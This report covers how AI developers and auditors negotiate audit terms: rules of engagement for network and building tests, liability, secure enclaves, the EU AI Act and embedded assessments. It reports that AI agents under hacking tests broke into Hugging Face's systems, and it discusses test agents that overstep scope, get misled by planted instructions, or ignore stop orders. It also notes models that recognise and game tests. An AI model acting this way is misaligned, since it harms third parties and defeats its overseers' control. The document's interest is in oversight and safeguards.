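If testers find a way to take over an important system, they should report it immediately. FedRAMP required a clause saying so in the rules of engagement. Dunmore's engineers may then want to fix the flaw right away, which is good for security but can spoil the rest of the test. The parties should therefore agree in advance how to handle urgent repairs.

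For changes to the original terms, Scarfone and colleagues advise testers to get specific permission, normally in writing, from the person who signed the rules or the person in command. An engineer who suggests testing another server usually has no authority to widen the scope.

### Data, logs and leftover tools

Testers who get into a system may see customers' conversations, passwords or the model weights. Dunmore will want them to copy as little as possible, but the auditor needs enough evidence to defend a finding if Dunmore disputes it. A masked screenshot or the name and size of a file is often enough. When they test the weight storage, testers can prove they had access by retrieving a dummy file that contains a unique code, which avoids exposing anything valuable.

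FedRAMP barred testers from including usable passwords in their report, even in encrypted form. After a phishing test, in which staff are sent deceptive emails, testers had to destroy any captured passwords and report totals or job roles instead of names. FedRAMP also advised the provider to change every password afterwards.

The test report is dangerous because it describes how to break in. Scarfone and colleagues recommend encrypting the results and keeping them apart from everyday networks. Some clients forbid outside testers any access to the data after the final report. If an audit's results are public, the auditor could not answer a later challenge without the data. The parties could have someone independent keep a sealed copy for an agreed period.

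The testers should log the time of each action, the person and machine that performed it, the target, the tool and the exact command. If a staging server fails at 2.14 a.m., the log may show that a tester had just sent it an unusual request, or that nobody had touched it for hours. The log isn't conclusive, because some damage appears late, but without it the two sides can only argue about the cause.

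The European Commission's detailed rules on cleaning up require testers to shut down the channels they used to control machines, remove backdoors and other malicious software, and tell the bank which accounts they compromised. Testers must also plan for backups being restored. A backup that Dunmore makes during the test could contain one of the testers' tools, and restoring it a year later would bring the tool back.

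### Who pays if something breaks

Scarfone and colleagues say that lawyers should always help plan intrusive tests and may add indemnity and limitation of liability clauses to the contract. In an indemnity, one side promises to cover certain losses or claims that the other side faces. A limitation of liability, or cap, sets the most that one side can owe the other.

Suppose the auditor charges $80,000 and a mistake stops Dunmore's service, which costs Dunmore $2 million. If the contract caps the auditor's liability at its fee, Dunmore bears 96% of the loss. Without a cap, one such mistake could bankrupt a small auditor, so it will refuse the job, charge far more or avoid the riskier tests. Avoiding those tests is bad for the audit because they may be the informative ones.

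The two sides might each accept the risks they can best control. They could cap the auditor's liability for ordinary mistakes at the amount its insurance covers, perhaps $1 million, with no cap if the auditor deliberately leaves the scope or leaks data. In return, Dunmore could promise to cover third-party claims if it listed an address that wasn't its own or claimed authority it didn't have.

A cap does not bind the cloud provider, which could still claim the full cost of damaged equipment from the auditor. Dunmore's indemnity therefore matters, though its value depends on whether Dunmore can pay.

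Insurance helps when neither side could pay. In the EU's bank tests, outside testers must normally have full professional indemnity insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. In exceptional circumstances, a bank may hire testers who don't meet this requirement if it takes other measures against the risk and records them. An AI auditor should check its policy for exclusions before signing, particularly for physical entry, work in other countries and harm caused by automated tools. Dunmore should ask for the policy wording as well as the certificate, since the certificate may not list the exclusions.

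### Permission to enter a building

A physical security test needs most of the same terms, but the testers are also at risk, because a guard who finds them in a server room at night doesn't know that they work for an auditor.

The testers need the landlord's consent to test anything in the building that Dunmore does not control, such as the lock on the street door. The letter of consent should name the doors, floors and methods. It should come from someone with authority to bind the landlord, which a receptionist or caretaker may not have.

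Scarfone and colleagues recommend a form, with signatures and contact details, that testers can show to guards or the police. For Dunmore's test, a useful letter would include:

- the testers' full names, matching the identity documents they carry;
- the addresses, dates and hours of the test;
- the permitted methods, in plain words such as "opening locks with tools";
- the signatures of Dunmore, the landlord and, for the data centre, its operator;
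- two phone numbers that someone will answer throughout the test.

Anyone can forge a letter, so a guard has good reason to distrust the phone numbers printed on it. It is safer for the guard to confirm the test by calling a number the security company already has on file. A test might use a false letter to see whether guards check, but only if everyone who signed the real one agrees.

The parties may disagree about whether to warn the police. A warning reduces the danger of an armed response, but guards may hear of it, which would ruin the test. The parties could tell a senior officer shortly before the test and ask that officer to inform the patrol only if someone raises an alarm. The Iowa arrests suggest that the warning should go to whoever has final authority over the building.

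The rules also need safety limits. Testers should carry no weapons, never run from or struggle with a guard, and identify themselves as soon as anyone detains them. The rules should forbid impersonating police officers or firefighters, since it may be a crime and could make staff hesitate in a real emergency. They should also forbid blocking fire exits, setting off fire alarms and entering areas with exposed high-voltage equipment. A data centre operator may also want to rule out any contact with cooling controls, because overheating can shut down a whole hall.

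A tester might deceive staff by pretending to be a courier, or by inventing a sick child to make a receptionist hurry. The second story is more manipulative, and Dunmore may learn little more from it than from the first. FedRAMP required the parties to work out acceptable cover stories before signing the rules of engagement, and the European Commission requires ethical limits on deception in the plan of attack. Scarfone and colleagues advise clients to use the results to improve security instead of singling out the people who were fooled.

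### Dunmore's scope table

In negotiated terms, the owner of what is tested and the signatory often differ. A supplier may own something that only Dunmore can sensibly agree to have tested, or both may have to sign.

| Asset | Owner | Signatory | Permitted tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software on the staging servers | Dunmore | Dunmore's head of security, within the cloud provider's standing rules | Port, vulnerability and credentialed scans; exploits on a copy first; no flooding |
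| Machines and network beneath the staging servers | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | None without separate written approval |
| Public API | Dunmore | Dunmore's head of security | Attacks from the testers' own customer accounts, at an agreed rate |
| Storage that holds the weights | Data-centre company; Dunmore owns the files | Both | Attempt to remove a dummy file; no opening or copying of real weights |
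| Machines running a training job | Data-centre company; Dunmore controls the job | Both | Review of settings; slow scans during planned pauses; no exploits |
| Outside model used as a filter | Another AI company | That company | None unless it agrees; a stand-in replaces it during the test |
| Dunmore's office | Landlord; Dunmore is the tenant | Both | Following staff through doors; testing badges; no damage |
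| Lobby, lifts and street door | Landlord | Landlord | Entry in working hours; lockpicking only on named doors |
| Data-centre entrance and hall | Data-centre company | Data-centre company | One attempt to reach Dunmore's machines; no contact with other customers' racks |
| Employees' own phones and accounts | The employees | Each employee | None |

Each row needs an address or location, a time window and an emergency contact before the testers can use it. If a signature is missing on the first day, the testers can begin with the complete rows.

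### What AI changes

Most of these terms would suit any company that runs servers, but AI work makes some of them harder to agree.

A provider may divide expensive AI chips, or the fast network between them, among several customers. An exploit that crashes the software controlling a chip could stop another customer's work. An auditor might also want to test whether one customer can read data that another has left in a chip's memory. FedRAMP's arrangement with two test accounts offers a model. The provider reserves a machine, the auditor rents space on it under two accounts, and the testers look for data they put there themselves.

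**Long training runs.** Training a large model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and a failure in one machine may halt the rest. Developers save their progress at intervals, so a crash rarely destroys the whole run. If Dunmore trains on 2,000 chips, saves every three hours and needs an hour to restart, an interruption wastes an average of two and a half hours, or 5,000 chip-hours. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, that is $15,000. Damage to the saved copies would be far worse, as would a small change to the training data that nobody noticed for weeks. Dunmore could reasonably bar testers from writing to the storage that holds the copies and data, and require a separate backup before testing starts. Permanently excluding the training machines would be less reasonable, since a developer that always has a run in progress could then avoid the test forever.

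One of Dunmore's filters may send each customer's message to a model that another company hosts. When the auditor attacks Dunmore's system with harmful prompts, the prompts reach that company too. The company may treat them as abuse and suspend Dunmore's account, which would break the live service. Dunmore can ask the company for permission or replace the filter with a simple stand-in during the test, but with a stand-in the auditor learns nothing about how well the real filter works.

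An auditor may use an AI agent that chooses its own targets and commands. Unlike a human tester, an agent can't be held responsible for breaking the rules of engagement. It may misread the rules or lose track of them during a long task, and instructions in a file on the target machine could also mislead it. Because agents work fast, one can repeat a mistake hundreds of times before anybody notices.

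The auditor therefore needs controls that work whatever the agent does. All the agent's traffic can pass through a gateway that blocks addresses outside the scope, enforces the rate limit and keeps its own log. The agent's logins can expire when the permitted hours end, and a person can approve each exploit. The emergency stop should cut the agent's connection, since the agent may not stop when told to. The EU's bank tests already require ordinary attack tools to have "scope and date kill switches".

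A gateway at the auditor's end can't stop the agent from attacking other machines through a staging server it has taken over, because that traffic never passes through the gateway. Dunmore also has to restrict outgoing connections from the staging network, or the agent could reach another company's systems from Dunmore's address.

The contract should also name the company that runs the agent's model. An agent that works through an outside AI service sends that service what it finds, including network maps and perhaps passwords. If the service belongs to one of Dunmore's competitors, Dunmore may insist on a model the auditor can run on its own machines, even if that model is less capable.

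## What AI developers grant auditors by contract, commitment and law

AI developers and their auditors rarely publish the contracts they sign, so outsiders learn about access mainly from audit reports, announcements and standards. *Audit Cards* (2025) analyzed existing evaluation reports and found that most omitted the level and type of access to the model, as well as the auditors' backgrounds and conflicts of interest.

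The most detailed public terms are between OpenAI and a few research organisations it invited in during the second half of 2026. OpenAI chose these organisations and agreed to let them describe the terms. Its unpublished contracts, and those of other developers, may give auditors less, though some may give more. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR their most capable internal models and extensive private information for a report on AI agents in May 2026.

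### An ordinary evaluation before release

According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers typically assess a model in two stages. Their own staff first test whether the model has dangerous abilities, then whether its safeguards work, and outsiders can help at either stage. The Forum's members bring in outsiders "where appropriate", so each company decides when to do so.

Early in 2026, *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* reported that independent auditors typically had access only to public APIs and could rarely examine training data, code or training documents. Some evaluators got more access, but sometimes for only a few days, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

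The developer also sets the release date, so it can release the model before the evaluators have finished. Their main bargaining tool is to withdraw. If they do, the developer may lose only a paragraph in its system card, the document published alongside a new model, and it can look for less demanding evaluators.

In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* objected that AI safety claims still relied entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they had chosen. It proposed an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. Evaluators who didn't depend on the developer for money could refuse bad terms, but the developer would still control access to the model.

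### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let three outsiders work on its premises to investigate the agents' behaviour, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), discloses more than usual about the terms of the investigation.

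On 29 July, the two sides agreed on seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the test had encouraged them. OpenAI asked for the last question, and the others resembled ones METR had proposed the day before in a general plan for such investigations.

The agreement excluded several other questions from METR's plan, including whether the incident was part of a broader pattern and how the behaviour had arisen in training. It also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended and whether OpenAI's own investigation was adequate. The investigators therefore had no mandate to examine the security of OpenAI's network during their six days inside the company.

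| Term | Evaluation before a release, as of early 2026 | METR and Redwood's investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | What a new model can do | What particular agents had already done |
| Time | Sometimes less than a week, usually off site | Six days on site, in three visits |
| Model | Queries, sometimes without refusals | No queries to the main model involved |
| Records | Few private documents | About 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries |
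| Staff | One interview, in the deepest assessments | Nine researchers "in some depth" |

The investigators got more records and more conversations with staff than an ordinary evaluator gets, but less access to the model that mattered most. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. OpenAI let the investigators use another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, which they needed to analyse the transcripts.

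According to The Decoder, METR had said a thorough investigation would require the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews, and automated searches of the training data. METR expected this to take weeks or months. At OpenAI it got the transcripts and interviews, but the terms excluded investigating how the behaviour arose in training.

METR could not search OpenAI's systems for evidence and had to ask for it. OpenAI at first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators noted the limits of this set in their drafts. OpenAI invited them back and eventually provided 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators already had some of these.

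The investigators then checked the collection for gaps by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this, they estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. When a developer selects the evidence, other auditors could use the same check if they have a second set of records to compare it with, but they would not detect events that the developer had removed from both.

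METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free API credits. The computing alone for this narrow investigation cost about as much as Brundage and colleagues estimated for an entire AAL-1 audit. An auditor with free access to the records but no budget for analysis could have read only a small part of them. OpenAI also raised the investigators' rate limit for its model from 40 million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute to 400 million, which the published terms did not require.

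OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed only 30 verbatim passages from the agents' reasoning, whereas the investigators' private report contained more than 100. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. The statement lets METR warn readers about a damaging cut without revealing its content.

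METR also wrote that it depends on good relationships with developers. While drafting the report and negotiating redactions, its staff knew they might discourage companies from inviting investigators after future incidents, which affected some of their judgement calls. They stand by their conclusions, but their admission shows that a developer can influence a report without threatening the auditor, because both know that the developer can decline to invite the auditor again.

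### The evaluators' own minimum terms

Evaluators can resist this pressure better if they all insist on the same conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published a standard called AEF-1 on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, founded and chairs the Forum. Evaluators who use AEF-1 complete a checklist that shows readers the conditions they worked under, including anything they lacked.

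AEF-1 is more specific about independence than about how much access is sufficient. The developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that these rules have large gaps. The checklist question is whether any evaluator works for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation. An evaluator who left the company last month, recently finished consulting for it or is waiting for a job offer can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually ask about a longer period, such as the previous 48 months at *PNAS*.

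In one case Bak-Coleman describes, METR assessed Anthropic while one of the evaluators was discussing a job there, and the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was still "No". He cites METR's own disclosures, so readers could learn of the conflict even though the question was too narrow to cover it. A less forthcoming evaluator could have given the same answer without disclosing the job discussions.

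AEF-1 also doesn't expressly prevent one developer from controlling another developer's evaluator. In April 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its assessors. If Anthropic still holds its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could still assess OpenAI. The public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

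Bak-Coleman's most serious objection is that AEF-1 cannot address the pressure METR described, which comes from an evaluator's hope of future access. More disclosure would not remove that pressure. Long contracts that a developer cannot easily end might help, as might a rule that someone other than the developer picks the evaluator, but a standard written by evaluators cannot impose either on a developer.

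AEF-1 makes it easier for an evaluator to refuse poor terms, because the evaluator can cite a published rule that competitors also follow. This works only while most credible evaluators follow the rule. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) cites early adoption by Transluce, METR and SecureBio, but developers still have plenty of other firms to hire.

### The promise of employee-level access

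Anthropic pledged to give embedded evaluators the same level of access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September 2026 that his company would do the same (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

The AI Evaluator Forum responded six days later with an open letter listing minimum conditions. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several evaluation organisations, who stand to gain from wider access. The signatories wanted evaluators to have the same access to systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior employees who do comparable work.

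OpenAI published its own expectations a few days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they consisted of four areas for assessment and seven principles. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is reasonable for a flaw that others could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that managers ignored a warning, because then it protects nobody outside the company.

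On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. Three days earlier, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* had described the terms of its six-week pilot, due to start in early December. These terms do not meet several of the letter's conditions.

| Condition in the open letter | Transluce's terms |
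|---|---|
| Access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety documents; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Publication, with redactions only to protect specified interests and for a limited time | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI may ask it to remove any non-public information; nothing on models used only internally |
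| Prompt and unfiltered contact with the board | Direct contact with the Safety and Security Committee if a dispute persists; the committee receives the full report |
| No payment that depends on the findings | No payment at all; OpenAI provides computing, devices and desks |
| Protection against retaliation | None stated |

The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious restriction because developers use their newest models internally before releasing them. The Hugging Face incident involved an unreleased model. Transluce can study at least one internal model and report its findings to the committee, but the public will learn only what it finds about released models.

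Six Apollo Research staff will work within OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice.

Mowshowitz quotes a condition of this work that limits what Apollo may publish from conversations with OpenAI employees. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, for example, Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, such as from logs. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken remarks, but it also lets the company keep an embarrassing remark out of the report when there is no other evidence. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

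Transluce negotiated a similar right and will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Both organisations can therefore publicise a refusal, though they can't overturn it, and OpenAI has to weigh the embarrassment of being seen to refuse. The right is less useful to an auditor who doesn't know what to request.

METR's first assessment concerns OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish some findings. Goodfire's role looks much like contract work to Mowshowitz.

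He considers the four assessors good choices but says the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported the same complaint from many AI safety researchers. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It also says that it and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, though they have not finalised the details.

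The complaint about the broken pledge is fair, but these terms still go well beyond those of an ordinary evaluation. Assessors will see material from training and have weeks or months to study it. This access may not lead to better findings, as Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) warns in its title, and the pilots have not yet reported results.

OpenAI's description of the resources it may share, as Mowshowitz quotes it, covers model checkpoints, source code, data, monitoring systems, documents and staff. It does not mention vulnerability scans or attempts to enter buildings. An assessor embedded in OpenAI's office therefore needs separate written authorisation, like any other visitor, to legally test the lock on the server room.

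### What the European Commission can demand

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, without the developer's consent. The Commission may do this when the information the developer has supplied is not enough to judge whether it complies with the law, or to investigate serious risks at EU level, particularly after a warning from the Commission's panel of scientific experts.

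The Commission can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can appoint independent experts to do the work. The article doesn't mention weights or activations, so a developer might dispute a demand for white-box access. The Commission could reply that the article covers more than queries, since it includes source code. The Act leaves the detailed procedure, including the selection of experts, to implementing rules.

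A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be €60 million. The European Commission's power to enforce these rules began in August 2026, so there is little record of enforcement.

Dunmore can limit a private auditor to seven questions, but under Article 92 the Commission decides the scope of its own request and only has to state the legal basis, purpose and reasons. An auditor that Dunmore hires gains none of these powers. Article 92 may still help that auditor a little, because Dunmore might accept a more searching private audit in the hope of avoiding an official one.

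The public may not learn much from an official evaluation, because officials and the experts they appoint have to protect trade secrets and Article 92 doesn't require the Commission to publish a report. An embedded assessor has weaker access rights but may be better able to tell the public what it found.

Article 92 also gives the Commission no right to enter a building. The power to enter comes from the Market Surveillance Regulation of 2019, the EU's general law on product safety, which lets national authorities make unannounced inspections and enter business premises. The AI Act extends this regulation to AI systems and allows authorities to carry out some of these checks remotely. If the same company makes both the model and the system built on it, the Commission's AI Office can act as the authority.

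These powers help officials gather evidence that a product breaks the rules, but they weren't designed for testing whether a burglar could reach the weights. They also don't apply abroad, so an inspector could enter an office in Dublin, if Dunmore had one, but not a data centre in Texas.

### The EU Code of Practice

Developers can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its chapter on safety and security promise to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test their riskiest models. They may skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one.

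The second exception could weaken an evaluator's bargaining position. If Dunmore offers one week, black-box access and a veto over publication, serious evaluators may decline. Dunmore could then say that it looked and found nobody. The AI Office would have to ask what terms Dunmore offered, as well as whether it advertised.

Who counts as a qualified and independent evaluator also matters. The European Commission's AI Office held a workshop on this and published a report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. A strict definition would exclude firms friendly to developers but leave fewer evaluators to choose from, so more developers could claim they had found none.

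The Code's security appendix is more relevant to network and physical testing because it covers access to networks and premises as well as to weights. Its methods for checking a company's defences include red-teaming and, in some circumstances, outside security reviews. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same objectives. These security checks are separate from the evaluation of the model, so the people who test what Dunmore's model can do have no right under the Code to scan the company's staging servers.

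Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in some other way. The Code therefore influences what evaluators can expect, even from companies that haven't signed it.

### Government testing and state law in the United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is the main federal testing centre for AI. In August 2024, under its former name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after release. These agreements are voluntary, but a developer may find it harder to refuse a government, which is also a large customer, than a research group.

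In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating a framework for federal vetting of the most advanced AI models. Newsday (2026) reported that participation was voluntary for developers and that the government could examine the models' national security risks for up to a month before release. Many private evaluators have had less than a month.

The framework was confidential. In September, a coalition letter published by ARI (2026), an advocacy group, asked the White House to release it. Keeping some security tests secret makes sense, because a developer could train a model to pass a test it had seen. The same concern doesn't apply to the general terms, such as how long the government has and what it may ask for. If these were public, private auditors could cite them when negotiating their own terms.

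California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they use outside evaluators to assess catastrophic risks and to report, when they release a new model, how involved outside evaluators were. It doesn't require them to hire an evaluator or grant one specific access, so a developer can comply by stating that nobody outside the company tested the model. The law affects bargaining between developers and auditors mainly by making it public when a model had no outside testing.

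The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes state and federal bills on outside assessment, as well as executive actions and industry proposals.

### The White House accord and its deadline

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on the safety of advanced AI. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The Free Press Journal describes it as voluntary but "morally binding" and says it leaves room for federal legislation (*US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

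The accord had no deadlines until December, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX accepted those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

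The commitment to "hire an external auditor" sets a date for hiring but, as Stan points out, none for finishing the audit. It also does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what access they get or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. If Dunmore had signed, it could meet the deadline by hiring a consultancy on 30 December to read its written safety policies and report privately to its managers. It would not have to let anyone query the model, let alone scan a server. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the deal for the companies as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

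Voluntary terms have some advantages. Audit methods are changing quickly, and a law passed in 2026 might have required tests that models can already recognise and game. Legislators would have struggled to keep it up to date. A company can also widen access mid-project without waiting for a rule to change, as OpenAI did when it invited METR back twice. OpenAI might have been more guarded if every document it shared could have become evidence in an enforcement case.

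These advantages depend on the company's goodwill. OpenAI was free to stop after METR's first two-day visit, when the investigators had seen about 285 transcripts. A law could set a few basic terms that would not go out of date as models improve, such as a minimum period, a right to publish refusals and a ban on payment that depends on the result. It could leave the choice of methods to auditors.

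Mowshowitz says OpenAI presented its embedded assessments as a way to meet its commitments under the accord, and he finds this plausible. If so, a vague promise has led to a fairly demanding arrangement at one company, though the other five companies may interpret the promise differently.

The deadline gives auditors some temporary leverage, because six large companies need to hire one in the same month and few organisations have the skills. A respected auditor could use this leverage to ask for the rights that Transluce and Apollo obtained, and to add a network test with its own written scope. It would have to sign before January to get the most from that leverage, and a company in a hurry can always hire a less demanding firm.

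## On-site work, remote secure access and facility inspection

An auditor who has been formally granted access must still agree with the developer on where to use it. Developers have good reason to prefer their own premises when an audit involves material they must protect. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, also call on-site evaluation the preferred format, because the developer keeps full control over its weights and training data and outsiders have fewer chances to take them.

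Auditors working on site can read documents the company would not send, ask the engineer who wrote a log entry what it means, and move from one record to the next as questions arise. METR and Redwood Research obtained most of their transcripts at OpenAI by going back after seeing the first batch.

The disadvantage for auditors is that the developer can watch them work and may see their test questions. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure testing environments that stop the developer from observing or influencing the tests and stop auditors from leaking the developer's secrets.

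### Company laptops, clean rooms and clean teams

The simplest safeguard is to make auditors use the developer's own computers. Brundage and colleagues suggest monitored devices issued by the company, and OpenAI is supplying devices and desks for Transluce's pilot. On these devices, Dunmore can block copying, record which files the auditor opens, and erase everything afterwards. The record would help trace a leak, but it would also show Dunmore which managers the auditor had begun to suspect. An independent party could instead hold the record and release it only if there are signs of a leak.

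Company mergers offer a more elaborate model. Before two rivals merge, the buyer wants to see the other firm's prices and customer contracts. But the deal may fall through, and competition law may forbid the firms to share such details until it closes. They therefore put the documents in a **clean room**, which can be a physical room or an isolated computer system. A **clean team** of people who take no part in pricing or sales reads the documents and gives the managers only totals and conclusions.

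At Dunmore, a few named auditors could read the training records in a room without phones or internet, and the rest of their firm would see only their conclusions. These auditors would also have to avoid work for Dunmore's competitors for an agreed period, perhaps a year, since they can't forget what they have read. This restriction is expensive for a small audit firm in a field with few developers and few experts. The comparison with mergers is also imperfect, because a merger's clean team has to convince only the buyer that hired it, while an AI auditor has to convince a public that can't see the evidence either.

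Brundage and colleagues also mention compartmentalisation, in which different auditors examine different parts of the company. One auditor might see how Dunmore stores its weights and another how it trains its models, so neither could describe the whole operation to a rival. Export controls can require a similar division, because they may bar foreign nationals from seeing certain technical information.

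When each auditor sees only one compartment, they may all miss a problem that spans two. The storage auditor might find that a training tool has permission to read the weights, without knowing that the same tool sends data to an outside supplier. A lead auditor therefore needs to see everyone's findings, but not necessarily all the documents behind them.

The parties also need rules about what may leave the room. Limiting the amount of data that can leave protects the secrets that take up the most storage, such as model weights. If Dunmore's weights fill one terabyte and the room's only outgoing connection carries ten megabytes a day, copying them out would take about 274 years, but the auditor's report would easily fit within the limit. Tlaie and Farrell recommend limiting bandwidth in this way for remote evaluations.

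A volume limit does not protect a training technique that can be described in a paragraph, so someone has to read the auditors' notes before they leave. That person should check the notes against a short, agreed list of secrets, because if Dunmore's lawyers can strike out anything they like, they can also strike out the findings. Tlaie and Farrell would add confidentiality training with simulated breaches, and contracts with clear penalties, but they warn that these measures must not weaken protections for whistleblowers.

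### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave can protect both the developer's secrets and the auditor's, while a clean room does little to protect the auditor's. An enclave is a part of a computer in which the chip encrypts everything in memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip also holds a secret key from its manufacturer, which it uses to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. The auditor and the developer each check that this fingerprint matches the software they approved before the auditor sends in the test questions and the developer sends in the model.

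OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial, which used an enclave on an NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip, in Microsoft's cloud. A researcher wrote the test code using invented stand-ins for the model and the data, and both organisations reviewed and approved it. The enclave then received the real model and questions over encrypted connections, ran the model on the questions, released the results and shut down.

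The arrangement hid the Institute's questions from Anthropic and Anthropic's weights from the Institute, but the questions and weights used were already public. GPT-2, an old model, stood in for Anthropic's own models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the Institute's confidential tests. The model's architecture was visible throughout.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. The transfers and computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the test. An auditor who wanted to follow up a strange result with new code would need a new round of approval.

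A more ambitious pilot followed in 2026, with real secrets on both sides. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google had let outsiders test one of its commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in an enclave. AVERI used prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that produces AI benchmarks. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the weights, and Google could see neither the prompts nor the model's answers.

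*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges gaps in its set-up. In its design, each side may hide parts of its code if the enclave restricts the hidden parts to a list of operations that can't send data out. Google's model depended on too much proprietary code for this, so AVERI accepted the set-up without being able to inspect all the code. Google's services also signed and checked the fingerprint, and the enclave ran in Google's cloud.

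An enclave is supposed to remove the need to trust the cloud provider, but in this pilot Google was both the provider and the company being tested. The pilot probably kept the prompts from accidentally entering Google's training data. It would be less reassuring to an auditor who suspected the company of deliberate cheating.

The model fitted on a single H100, but the largest models need many chips, and the 2024 team had warned that a cluster of enclaves might leak information through the timing of messages between them. Still, testing a commercial model in an enclave is progress, because when Tlaie and Farrell wrote in early 2025, nobody knew whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. NIST also plans to run evaluations with OpenMined's software.

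An enclave can prove which program ran, but Dunmore could still load a better-behaved model than the one it sells. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests confirming that the code and weights in the enclave match those in use. Enclaves are best for tests that both sides can specify in advance. They can't replace an interview with an engineer or an on-site auditor who notices a missing record.

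### Counting and identifying chips

Checking claims about hardware requires different methods. Much of the research on these methods concerns international agreements, under which governments would check each other's data centres, or US export controls, which restrict where advanced chips may go. The same methods could test Dunmore's claim that it has 2,000 AI chips in its rented hall and no others, but few are ready to use.

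| Step | What it could establish at Dunmore | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
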